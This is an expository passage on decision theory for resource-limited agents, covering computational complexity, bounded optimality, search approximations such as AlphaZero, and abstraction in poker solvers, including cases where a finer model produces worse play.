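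Savage's complaint about planning a whole life was about the limits of human ability, so it is hard to defend the first reading by rejecting the opening premise and taking "can" to mean "could, with unlimited time". On that interpretation, the proverb would not be about time or effort, since a reasoner with unlimited time could plan a whole life if someone had listed the states.

The history of checkers supports the second premise. Schaeffer and colleagues needed seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to build the database of positions with up to eight pieces. In 2001 the same computation took a month. The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the hardware. The team estimated that a database of the whole game would fill an impractical 10^18 bytes or so, even after excellent compression. A search with no database would visit about 10^21 positions on very optimistic assumptions, and would take more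 than a lifetime. Combining a partial database with a search made the problem feasible, though the model, which is the rules of checkers, stayed the same throughout.

One objection to the third premise is that people often choose well without following anything like an algorithm. A grandmaster can see a strong move at a glance. People disagree about whether her brain is computing when she does this, and Rust cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks conscious thought is partly non-algorithmic. The premise doesn't depend on the answer, because a player who simply sees a good move has not looked ahead, and to know that no other move is better, she has to work it out.

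The conclusion applies only to problems with a complete model, so quick arithmetic does not make Thoma's boat decision a small-world problem.

### How hard are fully specified problems?

Complexity theory studies how the amount of computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If an algorithm takes n² steps on a problem of size n, going from size 30 to size 60 multiplies the number of steps by four, compared with about a billion if it takes 2^n steps. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

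Complexity theorists sort harder problems into classes by the time or memory an algorithm would need. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table gives the classes for several kinds of decision problem. In each problem, the agent has a full description, including all the probabilities.

| Decision problem | Class | Meaning |
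|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | P | Some algorithm solves it in polynomial time |
| Partial observation, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
| Chess on an n × n board | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential time is enough, and in the worst case nothing less will do |
| Decentralised control, limited number of steps | NEXP-complete | Exponential time is enough to check a proposed solution, but finding one may take longer still |
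| Partial observation, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs |

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees which state it is in, and it can apply the value equation to each state once for every remaining step. With 1,000 states and 10 acts, updating all the values takes about 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10 million multiplications, so planning 100 steps ahead takes about a billion, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. For an unlimited number of steps with discounting, the standard technique of linear programming gives an exact answer in time polynomial in the number of states. But that number doubles with each yes-or-no fact used to describe the agent's situation, so 30 facts give 2^30 states, over a billion.

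When the boat's owner cannot see the hull, she has to plan for possible histories of observations and acts. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for a limited number of steps under these conditions is PSPACE-complete. She needs little memory, because she can examine the histories one branch at a time and keep only the current branch and some running totals. But the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps, and no known method avoids this growth in every case. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method is impossible, although most theorists expect it is.

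Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. However far ahead the agent looks, a longer plan might do better. Discounting makes this less serious in practice. If no reward exceeds 10 and γ is 0.9, all rewards after step 100 are worth less than 0.003 in total, so the agent can ignore them and still be almost exactly right. An algorithm can then solve the 100-step problem, though it may be very slow.

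Decentralised control involves several agents who share a goal but have their own observations. Rust describes a simple case from a 1985 paper by Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans, in which two agents each receive a private signal and then choose an act. They want decision rules that minimise their joint expected cost. Suppose each has 10 possible signals and 5 possible acts. If they can share their signals, they need only find the best pair of acts for each pair of signals, which takes 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 evaluations. If they cannot, each needs a rule that depends only on its own signal. Each agent has 5^10 possible rules, or nearly 10 million, so there are almost 10^14 pairs of rules. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the problem without communication is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. When the agents act over many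 steps, their rules must cover whole histories of signals, and Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman proved in 2000 that the problem becomes NEXP-complete.

The result on chess dates from 1981, when Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a forced win on a large board may take exponentially many moves. In Othello every move fills a square, so a game can't have more moves than the board has squares. Othello on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete.

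All these problems have complete descriptions, but a complete description isn't enough to make a problem a small world. If the owner can't observe the state of the hull, her problem is no longer one of the cases known to be solvable in polynomial time, even though the boat itself hasn't changed. If her plans also have no time limit, the problem may be undecidable.

### Objections to the resource-relative reading

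Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, but chess is played on a board of fixed size, 64 squares. A single finite game has no such growth rate, because a large enough table could list the best move for every position. The classes can even mislead about particular games. Checkers generalized to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, a class at least as hard as the one for Othello, yet ordinary checkers has the more secure solution because far fewer positions can arise on its board. A polynomial algorithm may also be useless in practice. One that takes n^10 steps needs 10^20 steps for a problem of size 100.

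This is a good reason not to define "small" by complexity class. The argument from the three premises depends instead on whether a particular agent can solve a particular problem with the resources it has. Rust similarly argues that in economics an intractable problem is not necessarily an impossible one, and that whether the available hardware can find a sufficiently precise answer in the available time is an empirical question. Complexity results are still useful evidence because they indicate how much a faster computer will help, which for an exponential problem is usually very little. If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time.

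Another difficulty is that a player can know a winning strategy exists without knowing what it is, as happens in Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she had moved second. If the strategy required a cell she already occupied, she could place a stone anywhere else, because an extra stone never does harm in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must have one. The proof does not identify any of that strategy's moves. Computers have found winning strategies for small boards, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody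 knows one for large boards.

So a winning strategy exists, and so does a very fast algorithm for choosing a winning opening move. Of the 121 programs that each print one cell of an 11 × 11 board and stop, at least one prints a winning opening move, but nobody knows which. For a problem to count as small, the agent must have the fast algorithm and some reason to trust its output. If the algorithm only had to exist, almost every finite problem would be small. The size of a problem therefore depends on the agent's knowledge as well as on time and memory. In the counter game, a player who notices that the losing positions are the multiples of three can play with a million counters after a single division, while a player who hasn't noticed needs a long table. Rust calls such know-how "knowledge capital" and counts it among the ways of making hard problems manageable.

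Some people find it odd to call a problem small for an agent that only looks up the answer. The ten-piece checkers database contains a position from which one side can force a win, but only after 279 moves, counting both players' moves. A program that can look up enough exact results can play such an ending perfectly, though no one could explain in general terms why its moves work. The size of a solution is also hard to predict from the size of the game. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (Mhalla and Prost, 2013) proves that a form of chess on a 5 × 5 board is a draw. A human can check the whole proof, although Mhalla and Prost judge the game's search space to be of the same order of magnitude as that of checkers.

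A correct table is as good as an explanation for choosing the best act. It saves time at the moment of choice, but somebody has to run the algorithm that fills it beforehand, and the agent needs memory to store it. An explanation also helps when the problem changes. If the rules of the counter game change to allow players to take up to three counters, someone who understands why multiples of three were losing can see that multiples of four now are, while someone with only a table has to compute a new one. Understanding therefore matters most to an agent whose rules may change, and such an agent probably did not have a complete model to begin with.

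### Bounded optimality

If a problem is too large for an agent, "choose the act with the highest expected utility" is advice it cannot follow. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard of rationality that an agent with a particular machine can always meet. They begin with an agent function f, which gives an action at each moment for everything the agent has perceived so far. V(f, E) is the expected utility of behaving that way in a set of environments E, each with a probability. The perfectly rational agent function is

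f_opt = the f with the highest V(f, E)

A real agent is a program l running on a machine M, and thinking takes time. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for M if some program on M produces the right actions at the right moments. A function may be computable, in that a program eventually produces the answer, without being feasible. In tournament chess, a program could in principle search every line to the end and find the perfect move, but it would lose on time long before it finished. A bounded-optimal agent runs

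l_opt = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, which makes it bounded optimal for that machine. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify such a program.

Bounded optimality differs from some earlier attempts to account for limited resources. A system has "calculative rationality" if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10^50 times too long. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. But working out the best way to deliberate also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian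 avoid this regress by applying the standard of optimality to the program. The designer looks for the best program in advance, and the agent only has to run it.

In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for choosing an act. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an expected reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the agent must act at a known time, it should run the best procedure that will finish by then. In a second case, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent acts on the best procedure it has completed. Running only the 7-second procedure then yields an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one yields 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no program does better. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure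 finishes in 3.5 seconds and yields 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while the earlier sequence yields only 0.375, so the best program depends on the speed of the machine.

Strict bounded optimality is difficult to prove, because a trivial change in the machine may alter which program is best. Russell and Subramanian compare this with ordinary computer science, where "absolute efficiency is the aim, asymptotic efficiency is the game". They therefore define a looser standard. A program meets it if, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. A single program can meet this standard for many different kinds of deadline by running a series of procedures, each designed for twice as much time as the one before. In their example with three procedures, a machine four times as fast is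 enough.

In these terms, the resource-relative reading is that a problem is at the small end for a machine if f_opt is feasible on that machine, because the best program then behaves exactly as a perfectly rational agent would. Tic-tac-toe on a laptop meets this condition, but as far as anyone knows, tournament chess does not. The qualification about Hex still applies, because the agent must have a suitable program, whereas feasibility requires only that one exist.

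The best behaviour for a limited agent can also be very different from the best behaviour for an unlimited one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, they will defect in the last round, so by backward induction they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If the number of internal states each machine can have is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate, and both do better than if they always defected.

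The main weakness of bounded optimality is that somebody has to find the program. Searching through all the programs a machine can run will usually be harder than the decision the agent faces, and Russell and Subramanian prove optimality only for very simple agents, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code. They can reply that a designer searches once and the agent uses the result many times, and that learning can do part of the search. They also prove that an agent that learns its procedures from experience will come within a small margin of the best with high probability. But the value V(l, M, E) depends on a set of environments and their probabilities, and the designer has to supply both. So although bounded optimality doesn't require the agent to be able to compute its best act, it still requires the designer to list every relevant possibility.

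## How approximation replaces a big problem with a small one

The strongest chess programs play superbly even though they cannot compute the best opening move. At each turn, they complete a much smaller calculation and play the move it ranks highest. An agent facing a problem too big for it can replace it with a smaller one, either by keeping an accurate model and accepting an approximate solution or by simplifying the model until the agent can solve it exactly.

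Suppose the boat's owner knows that the hull has 30 planks, each either sound or rotten, which gives over a billion possible states. She can keep all of them in her model and estimate rough values for the few she might reach in the next year or two. Or she can track only the number of rotten planks, which leaves 31 states, and solve that smaller problem exactly. If the planks are interchangeable, she loses nothing by counting. But if a rotten plank near the keel is worse than one near the rail, the exact solution to the smaller problem is only an approximate solution for her boat.

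Extra computing time improves an approximate solution by letting her look further ahead in an accurate model, but it doesn't improve an approximate model, since solving the 31-state problem to more decimal places gives her no information about the keel. Both kinds of approximation leave the original problem as big as it was and give her a smaller one she can finish. She then needs some reason to think that a good answer to the smaller problem is a good answer to the original.

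### Cutting the search short

Depth-limited search follows the rules of a game exactly but stops after a fixed number of moves. At the positions where it stops, an evaluation function supplies a number in place of the result. A crude one for chess counts 1 for each pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. The value of a position p, searched d moves deep, is

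V_d(p) = the result, if the game is over at p
V_0(p) = e(p), the evaluation function, otherwise
V_d(p) = the maximum over legal moves m of −V_{d−1}(p·m), if d is at least 1

This is the formula for backward induction, with e(p) in place of everything beyond the cut. A win needs a score, say 1,000, that is higher than any amount of material can give.

Suppose material is level and a player can take a pawn with her queen, but another pawn defends it. A search one move deep values the capture at 1. A search two moves deep includes the opponent's recapture, so it values the capture at 1 − 9 = −8. Both searches use the same crude evaluation function, but the deeper one applies it after the recapture, where counting material is less misleading.

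If every position offers 30 moves, a search four moves deep ends in 810,000 positions, while a search to the end of an 80-move game would end in about 10^118. The program searches again after each reply from the opponent, so it will re-examine a doubtful evaluation of a position four moves ahead before the game reaches that position.

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a position from samples. Hammond traces the idea to Bruce Abramson's 1987 doctoral thesis, which proposed valuing a position at the average result of random play from there. The counter game shows why this can work. With four counters left, a player who takes one can force a win, while a player who takes two allows the opponent to force a win, so the true values are 1 and −1. If both sides play at random afterwards, the average results are 0.5 and 0. These estimates are far from the true values but still rank the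 moves correctly.

Random play is a poor guide when the opponent has one strong reply among many weak ones, as happens after a player takes two counters. The tree search deals with this by sampling promising moves more often. AlphaZero, a program that David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, also replaces the random play with a neural network trained to estimate results. One round of such a search goes as follows.

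1. Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each one it picks the move with the highest score, which combines the average result so far with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. The network estimates the result from that position and gives each legal move a probability of being the best.
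4. The program adds the estimate to the averages of all the moves on the path, reversing the sign at each step because the players alternate.

After a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often. A typical formula for the score of a move a is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average result, P(a) the network's probability for the move, N(a) the number of times the program has tried it, N the total for all moves in that position, and c a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, three moves might compare like this.

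| Move | Average result | Network's probability | Times tried | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The program tries C next, even though A has the better average, because a single sample of C is weak evidence. If the new estimate is −0.6, C's average falls to −0.1 and its score to about 0.24, and the search goes back to A.

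The network learns from games the program plays against itself. It adjusts its estimates towards the actual results and its probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest. A better network improves the search, which produces better games. Hammond also attributes the success of the chess program Stockfish to Monte Carlo search. That seems to be a mistake, since Stockfish relies on alpha-beta search with an evaluation function.

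### What errors in the values cost

With both methods, the agent chooses acts using estimated values, so it matters how much reward it can lose when an estimate is wrong. For a Markov decision process, this loss has a simple bound. Suppose an agent's estimate of every state's value is within ε of the true value. Suppose also that the agent acts greedily, meaning that at each step it chooses the act with the highest sum of the immediate reward and the discounted estimate for the next state.

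The estimate for the next state is off by at most ε, and discounting shrinks this to γε. At worst, the agent overrates one act by γε and underrates the best act by γε, so the act it chooses is at most 2γε worse than the best one. It can make the same mistake at every later step, and the discounted total is 2γε · (1 + γ + γ² + …). The whole loss is therefore at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.8, so an error of 0.1 in the estimates can lower the results by eighteen times as much.

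An agent can lose that much. Suppose that at each step it can stop, for a reward of 0, or carry on, for a reward of −0.18. Still going and having stopped both have a true value of 0, since the agent can always stop. Suppose it estimates the value of still going at 0.1 and of having stopped at −0.1. Carrying on then looks worth −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, and stopping looks worth 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. If the agent always breaks the tie by carrying on, it loses 0.18 at every step forever, a discounted total of 1.8.

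The loss is usually far smaller than the bound. The owner's boat is worth about 69 when sound and 62 when damaged. If her estimates are within 2.3 of these values, she makes no mistakes, because errors that small cannot make sailing a damaged boat look better than repairing it. For ε = 2.3, the bound would allow a loss of about 41.

Looking further ahead also reduces the loss. If the agent searches d steps deep before it uses its estimates, the bound becomes 2γ^d·ε / (1 − γ). Searching ten steps deep lowers the bound from 1.8 to about 0.7, but the search grows exponentially with depth.

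The result's hardest requirement is that the estimates be good in every state. In chess, the true value of a position is 1, 0 or −1. A player whose estimates were all within 0.4 of the true values would rate every winning position above every drawn one, and every drawn one above every lost one, and so would play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Proving that an evaluation function was that accurate would amount to solving chess. Programs can measure how well their evaluations predict results in the positions they encounter, which is useful but does not give the ε in the formula.

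### Decision trees with a cut

People facing ordinary decisions also stop looking ahead at some point and go by a general impression of what lies beyond it. Hammond models this by cutting a decision tree at some points and removing everything after them. Each cut becomes the end of a branch. Because the consequences were in the part he removed, the agent attaches a subjective evaluation to each cut instead. This is a single number, her estimate of the expected utility she would have calculated for the missing subtree if she could have analysed it in full.

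The would-be politician might end her decision tree after the first election. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome she is considering to 100 for the best, she puts winning at 70, losing at 30 and keeping her present job at 45. If her chance of winning is 0.4, standing is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46, which is more than 45, so she should stand. The 70 and the 30 summarize all the offices, campaigns and strains on her marriage that she could not list. The decision is very sensitive to these values. If she put winning at 67, standing would be worth 44.8, and she should keep her present job.

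Jones also replaced a branch with a number when he wrote 5 for the convertible, but he had calculated the 5 from the branch, whereas the politician has to guess her number.

Hammond argues formally that the standard case for expected utility still holds in a tree with cuts. In earlier work, he derived expected-utility maximisation from a condition on behaviour in finite trees. Roughly, an agent's choices should depend only on the lotteries over consequences that a tree makes available, not on the tree's shape, and this should hold in every subtree. He also needs a continuity condition, which rules out sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly. To cover trees with cuts, he adds the evaluations to the set of consequences. An agent who meets the conditions then maximises the expected value of a single utility function that agrees with her old one on ordinary consequences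 and assigns each cut its evaluation.

Hammond gives no separate proof, and says that the earlier results "obviously extend". That seems right, because the argument never depended on what the consequences were. For the same reason, though, he has proved little about the quality of the decision. The result implies that the politician should weigh 70 and 30 by their probabilities, but not that 70 is a good estimate. He accepts that full rationality would require some justification for the evaluations as well as for the utilities and probabilities.

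Hammond defines the number that replaces a subtree as the value a complete analysis would have given, assuming the best decision at every later point. But an agent who needs to cut her tree now will probably choose imperfectly later too. A checkers position that one side can win only after 279 moves is a win for a perfect player, but a human who expects to make a mistake along the way should value it closer to a draw. Ulysses valued sailing unbound by predicting what he would actually do. AlphaZero's network similarly learns to value positions from the results of the program's own games.

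Hammond uses his account to revise the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which an agent looks for an act that is good enough instead of the best one. He thinks it makes more sense to satisfice over models, so that the agent settles for a decision tree that is detailed enough and then finds the best act in it. After acting, she can drop the branches that are no longer possible and use the time saved to extend the rest.

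She does have to extend them. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. He said afterwards that he had worked out the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond thinks Kramnik was attached to his earlier plan and never revised his picture of the game, although the position was by then simple enough for thousands of weaker players to see the threat.

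A depth-limited search can also be described as an exact solution of an approximate model, a short game whose final scores come from the evaluation function. Whether a calculation approximates the solution or the model therefore depends partly on how one describes it. It still matters that a chess player can recover more of the real game by searching deeper, which some simplifications don't allow.

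### Poker and abstraction

Poker programs have used both kinds of approximation. In heads-up Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards and share up to five more, with four rounds of betting. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017; an extended version of a 2015 article) gives the number of states in this game as 3.16 × 10^17, fewer than in checkers. Because a player cannot see her opponent's cards, many of these states look the same to her. That leaves 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, each defined by everything the player can see when she has to act.

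Backward induction fails here even though the rules fully specify the game. To decide whether to call a bet in the last round, a player needs to know how likely her opponent is to be bluffing. That depends on which hands he would have played this way in earlier rounds, so she cannot solve the last round before the earlier ones. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. The strategies usually involve chance, such as bluffing with a certain hand one time in five.

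The usual method of finding an equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself repeatedly. At each decision point it keeps a running total, for each act, of how much better that act would have done than what it played. It then chooses acts in proportion to these totals, called regrets. If the regrets are 0 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, it calls three times in four and raises one time in four. Its average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

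The method needs memory for every decision point, and for years this was more memory than researchers had. From 2003, they instead solved simplified versions of the game and used the solutions to play the real one. They simplified the game by abstraction, which means treating many distinct states or acts as one.

Some abstraction leaves the solution unchanged. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, but the suits are interchangeable before any shared cards appear, so only 169 kinds of hand are different. Symmetries like this reduce the number of decision points from 3.19 × 10^14 to 1.38 × 10^13. Further reductions lose information. By the last round there are about 2.8 billion combinations of private and shared cards. A program that sorts hands into ten groups by strength in each of the four rounds has only 10^4 sequences of groups to consider, but it must play all the hands in a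 group the same way, including some that an expert would play differently.

The largest simplified version solved by 2012 had 3.8 × 10^10 decision points. Bowling and colleagues then computed a strategy for the whole game. Storing the strategy and the regrets would have taken 262 terabytes, but they compressed them to under 11. They ran a faster version of the algorithm on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Around 1997, two leading researchers in the field had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game.

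Their solution of the full game is approximate, but they call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish their strategy from a perfect one. They measure the remaining error by exploitability, the amount per hand that the strategy would lose on average to the most damaging possible opponent. It is below one thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. They chose this threshold by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, and always finds the most damaging reply. Over those 61 million hands, she would expect to win at most about 61,000 big blinds. Luck would typically move her total by about 39,000 in either direction, so she would still have roughly one chance in twenty of finishing behind.

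Unlike chess programmers, Bowling and colleagues can compute the exploitability of their strategy in the real game, so they know how large the error is.

In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to everything she has. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gave the first exact counts for the versions that programs play in competition, which researchers had previously only estimated. The method for limit poker does not carry over because there are too many possible bets. If each player has 20,000 chips and someone makes exactly one bet in each of the four rounds, there are roughly 6 × 10^15 possible betting sequences, even ignoring the cards. That is more than all the decision points in limit hold'em.

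A program can shrink the game by considering only bets of half the pot, the whole pot or everything a player has. The same four bets can then be made in at most 3^4 = 81 ways. The program solves this smaller game, but during play it has to match other bets to the sizes it considered. If an opponent bets 60% of the pot, for example, it might respond as if the bet had been half. Running the solver for longer brings the program closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game but may not improve its poker, as the next section explains.

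### The cost of a coarse state

Grouping poker hands is one example of how every limited agent treats different histories as the same situation. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) prove a general result about how much this reduces performance. Their agent cannot store its whole history of acts and observations, so it keeps a short summary, called an agent state, which it updates after each observation. It learns the value of each act in each agent state from experience. They assume nothing about the environment, which may be far more complex than the agent and need not be a Markov decision process.

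The cost depends on what they call distortion. Let Q(h, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect after history h if it now did a and then acted perfectly. Distortion is

Δ = the maximum over agent states s and acts a of [ the highest Q(h, a) − the lowest Q(h, a) ]

where h ranges over all the histories that the agent summarises as s. If the histories it lumps together always make the same acts equally valuable, Δ is 0. It is large if the agent lumps together two histories after which the same act is worth very different amounts. The definition takes the worst case over all sufficiently long planning horizons.

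Dong and colleagues prove that their agent's long-run average reward per step is at most 4Δ below the best possible, however many states the environment has. They also show that in some environments every policy that relies only on the agent state loses at least Δ per step, so no such bound could be more than four times tighter. Some common approximate methods can lose about τΔ, where τ is the number of steps it takes to judge how good a policy is. If τ is 100, that loss is about 25 times the 4Δ bound.

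In the boat example, the rewards are scaled so that sailing a sound boat earns 1 a year, sailing a damaged one earns 0.2 and repairing earns nothing. An owner who looks at the hull earns 2/3 a year on average. If she keeps no record of any kind, she has only one agent state, and her best policy is to sail in two years out of three, chosen at random. That earns 0.4 a year, about 0.27 less. The distortion is about 1.1, because sailing is worth that much more over the long term when the boat is sound than when it is damaged. The theorem therefore guarantees only that she loses no more than about 4.5 a year, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 1 a year.

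With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when Δ is below 0.25. Dong and colleagues say that such bounds tend to be very weak and do not predict performance accurately. The version of their agent that the theorem covers also learned extremely slowly in their simulation, and they had to adjust its settings to get good results in a reasonable time. The theorem does establish that Δ is the quantity to worry about. An agent can do well in an environment of any size if its summary distinguishes the histories that call for different actions, and it can safely forget other differences between histories.

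### Treating the rest of the world as given

An agent can also simplify its model by leaving out its own effect on the world. Someone who wants to buy a hundred shares in a large company looks up the price and buys if she thinks they are worth more. She does not ask how her order will change the price, or what other traders will infer from it. Write x for her own holdings and w for everything else. Her approximation is that

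P(x′, w′ | x, w, a) = P(x′ | x, w, a) · P(w′ | w)

The last factor does not contain her act a, so she can forecast the market once and use that forecast to compare all her plans. Without the approximation, she would need a separate forecast for each plan.

How well this approximation works depends on how many shares she buys. Suppose a share costs $100, she values it at $101, and every share she buys raises the price of her whole order by a hundredth of a cent. If she buys 100 shares, she pays $100.01 each and gains $99 instead of the $100 she expected. A fund that ignored its own effect on the price and bought 10,000 shares would push the price to $101 and gain nothing. It would gain the most, $2,500, by buying 5,000 shares at $100.50.

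In *Big-World Intuitions*, Sarah Constantin calls this kind of reasoning a "big-world" heuristic. The world is so large compared with you that you do better following generally sound rules than calculating how it will respond. Her examples include the small trader, a startup in a large market, and a chess player developing her pieces early in the game. She contrasts them with a chess endgame and an industry of a few large firms, where each player must work out the others' replies.

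Constantin uses the words in a different sense. Her assumption makes a problem easier, while a big-world problem is too large for the agent to model fully and solve. The stock market is too big for the small trader to model, but she can still buy her hundred shares sensibly because she doesn't need to model it. Constantin's chess endgame requires exact calculation, but it may be small enough to look up in a database.

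An agent that assumes its actions don't affect its environment may never discover that it is wrong. Dong and colleagues describe a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1. Slow service costs nothing and has an even chance of finishing in each time step, while fast service costs $0.50 and always takes one step. The arrival rate depends on the station's reputation, measured by the longest wait among the last twelve customers. A manager who always uses slow service sees a customer arrive in about one in ten of the steps when the station is free, and earns about $0.09 per step. If she assumes that this arrival rate is fixed, she will calculate that fast service would earn only $0.05 per step. In fact, if she always used fast service, a new customer would arrive as soon as the last one left, and she would earn $0.50 per step.

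A small experiment would not help her much. If she served one customer in ten quickly, the chance that all of the last twelve had waited only one step would still be less than one in a thousand, so her reputation would hardly change. The agent that Dong and colleagues designed learns to use fast service, even though its agent state records only whether a customer is present. It starts with optimistic estimates for acts it has rarely tried, so it tries fast service for long enough to observe arrivals increase.

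In an example from Hammond, the neglected effect falls on other people. An agency is considering deepening a village well. It can add up the costs of drilling and pumping and the benefits of more water, and treat everything outside the village as fixed. But the deeper well may lower the water table under neighbouring villages, depending on the size of the aquifer, which nobody has measured. The agency then has to decide whether to pay for a geological survey before it decides about the well. It can at least consider this from outside the aquifer, whereas an agent that has to model its own reasoning may have no such approximation.

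## When the simplified problem gives the wrong answer

An exact solution to a simplified problem is guaranteed to be correct for that problem, but it may not be correct for the original. Jones's bets on prices were perfectly consistent within his small world, a pseudo-microcosm, but they still revealed the wrong probabilities. For years, poker researchers assumed that a bigger computer would always give a better answer because it could solve a more detailed version of the problem. Some of them eventually tested that assumption.

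### Finer abstractions that lose more

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested whether less simplification makes for stronger play in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards: two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card and bets. The dealer then turns up a shared card, and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared one wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The game is small enough that the researchers could solve a simplified version and compute exactly how much the resulting strategy would lose to a perfect opponent in the real game.

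In the simplified versions, a player may be unable to tell some private cards apart, and she learns only whether the shared card matches hers. The losses below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| What the player can tell apart | What the opponent in the model can tell apart | Loss to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No private cards | No private cards | 755.8 |
| Kings from the rest | Kings from the rest | 272.2 |
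| Kings, queens and jacks | Kings, queens and jacks | 359.9 |
| Everything, as in the real game | Kings, queens and jacks | 491.0 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219.3 |
| Kings, queens and jacks | Everything | 55.2 |

A model in which both players can tell queens from jacks is closer to the real game, but the strategy it produces loses about a third more than the coarser model's. Letting the player distinguish all the cards, without changing her modelled opponent, increases the loss further. A game can have several equilibria, so Waugh and colleagues also looked for the least exploitable one in each model. In the finer model, that equilibrium still loses 357.7.

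Allowing more bet sizes changes the loss just as erratically. In a no-limit version where the only permitted bet is everything a player has, the solution loses 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet raises the loss to 373.3, but allowing four sizes lowers it to 94.0.

A game with two rows and four columns shows how extra detail can do harm. Both players choose at the same time, and each entry is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

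| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the row player chooses B. Her expected payoffs against the four columns are 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. Her best choice is p = 8/9, which guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 5.33.

Suppose her model contains only columns a and b. Every p from 5/8 to 1 looks equally good, with a guarantee of 7, and the true best choice is among them. Even the worst of them, 5/8, guarantees her 3.75 in the real game. If she adds column c to the model, the solution moves to p = 6/11. This seems to guarantee 6.36, but column d can hold her to 3.27. The model now includes column c, which gives her a low payoff if she plays B too often, but still lacks column d, which gives her a low payoff if she plays B too rarely.

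More computation can make this worse. A solver that stopped early, at p = 0.7, would guarantee her 4.2 in the real game. Running it to the end gains 0.46 in the model but loses 0.93 in the real game.

Adding options for her to the model can also hurt her. If the model has only row B and column c, she plays B, which guarantees her at least 5 against any column. If row A is added, she switches to it because it gets her 8 against c, but she gets nothing if her opponent plays column d. Similarly, in Leduc hold'em, a player with a full view of the cards learns to exploit an opponent with a limited view who exists only in the model.

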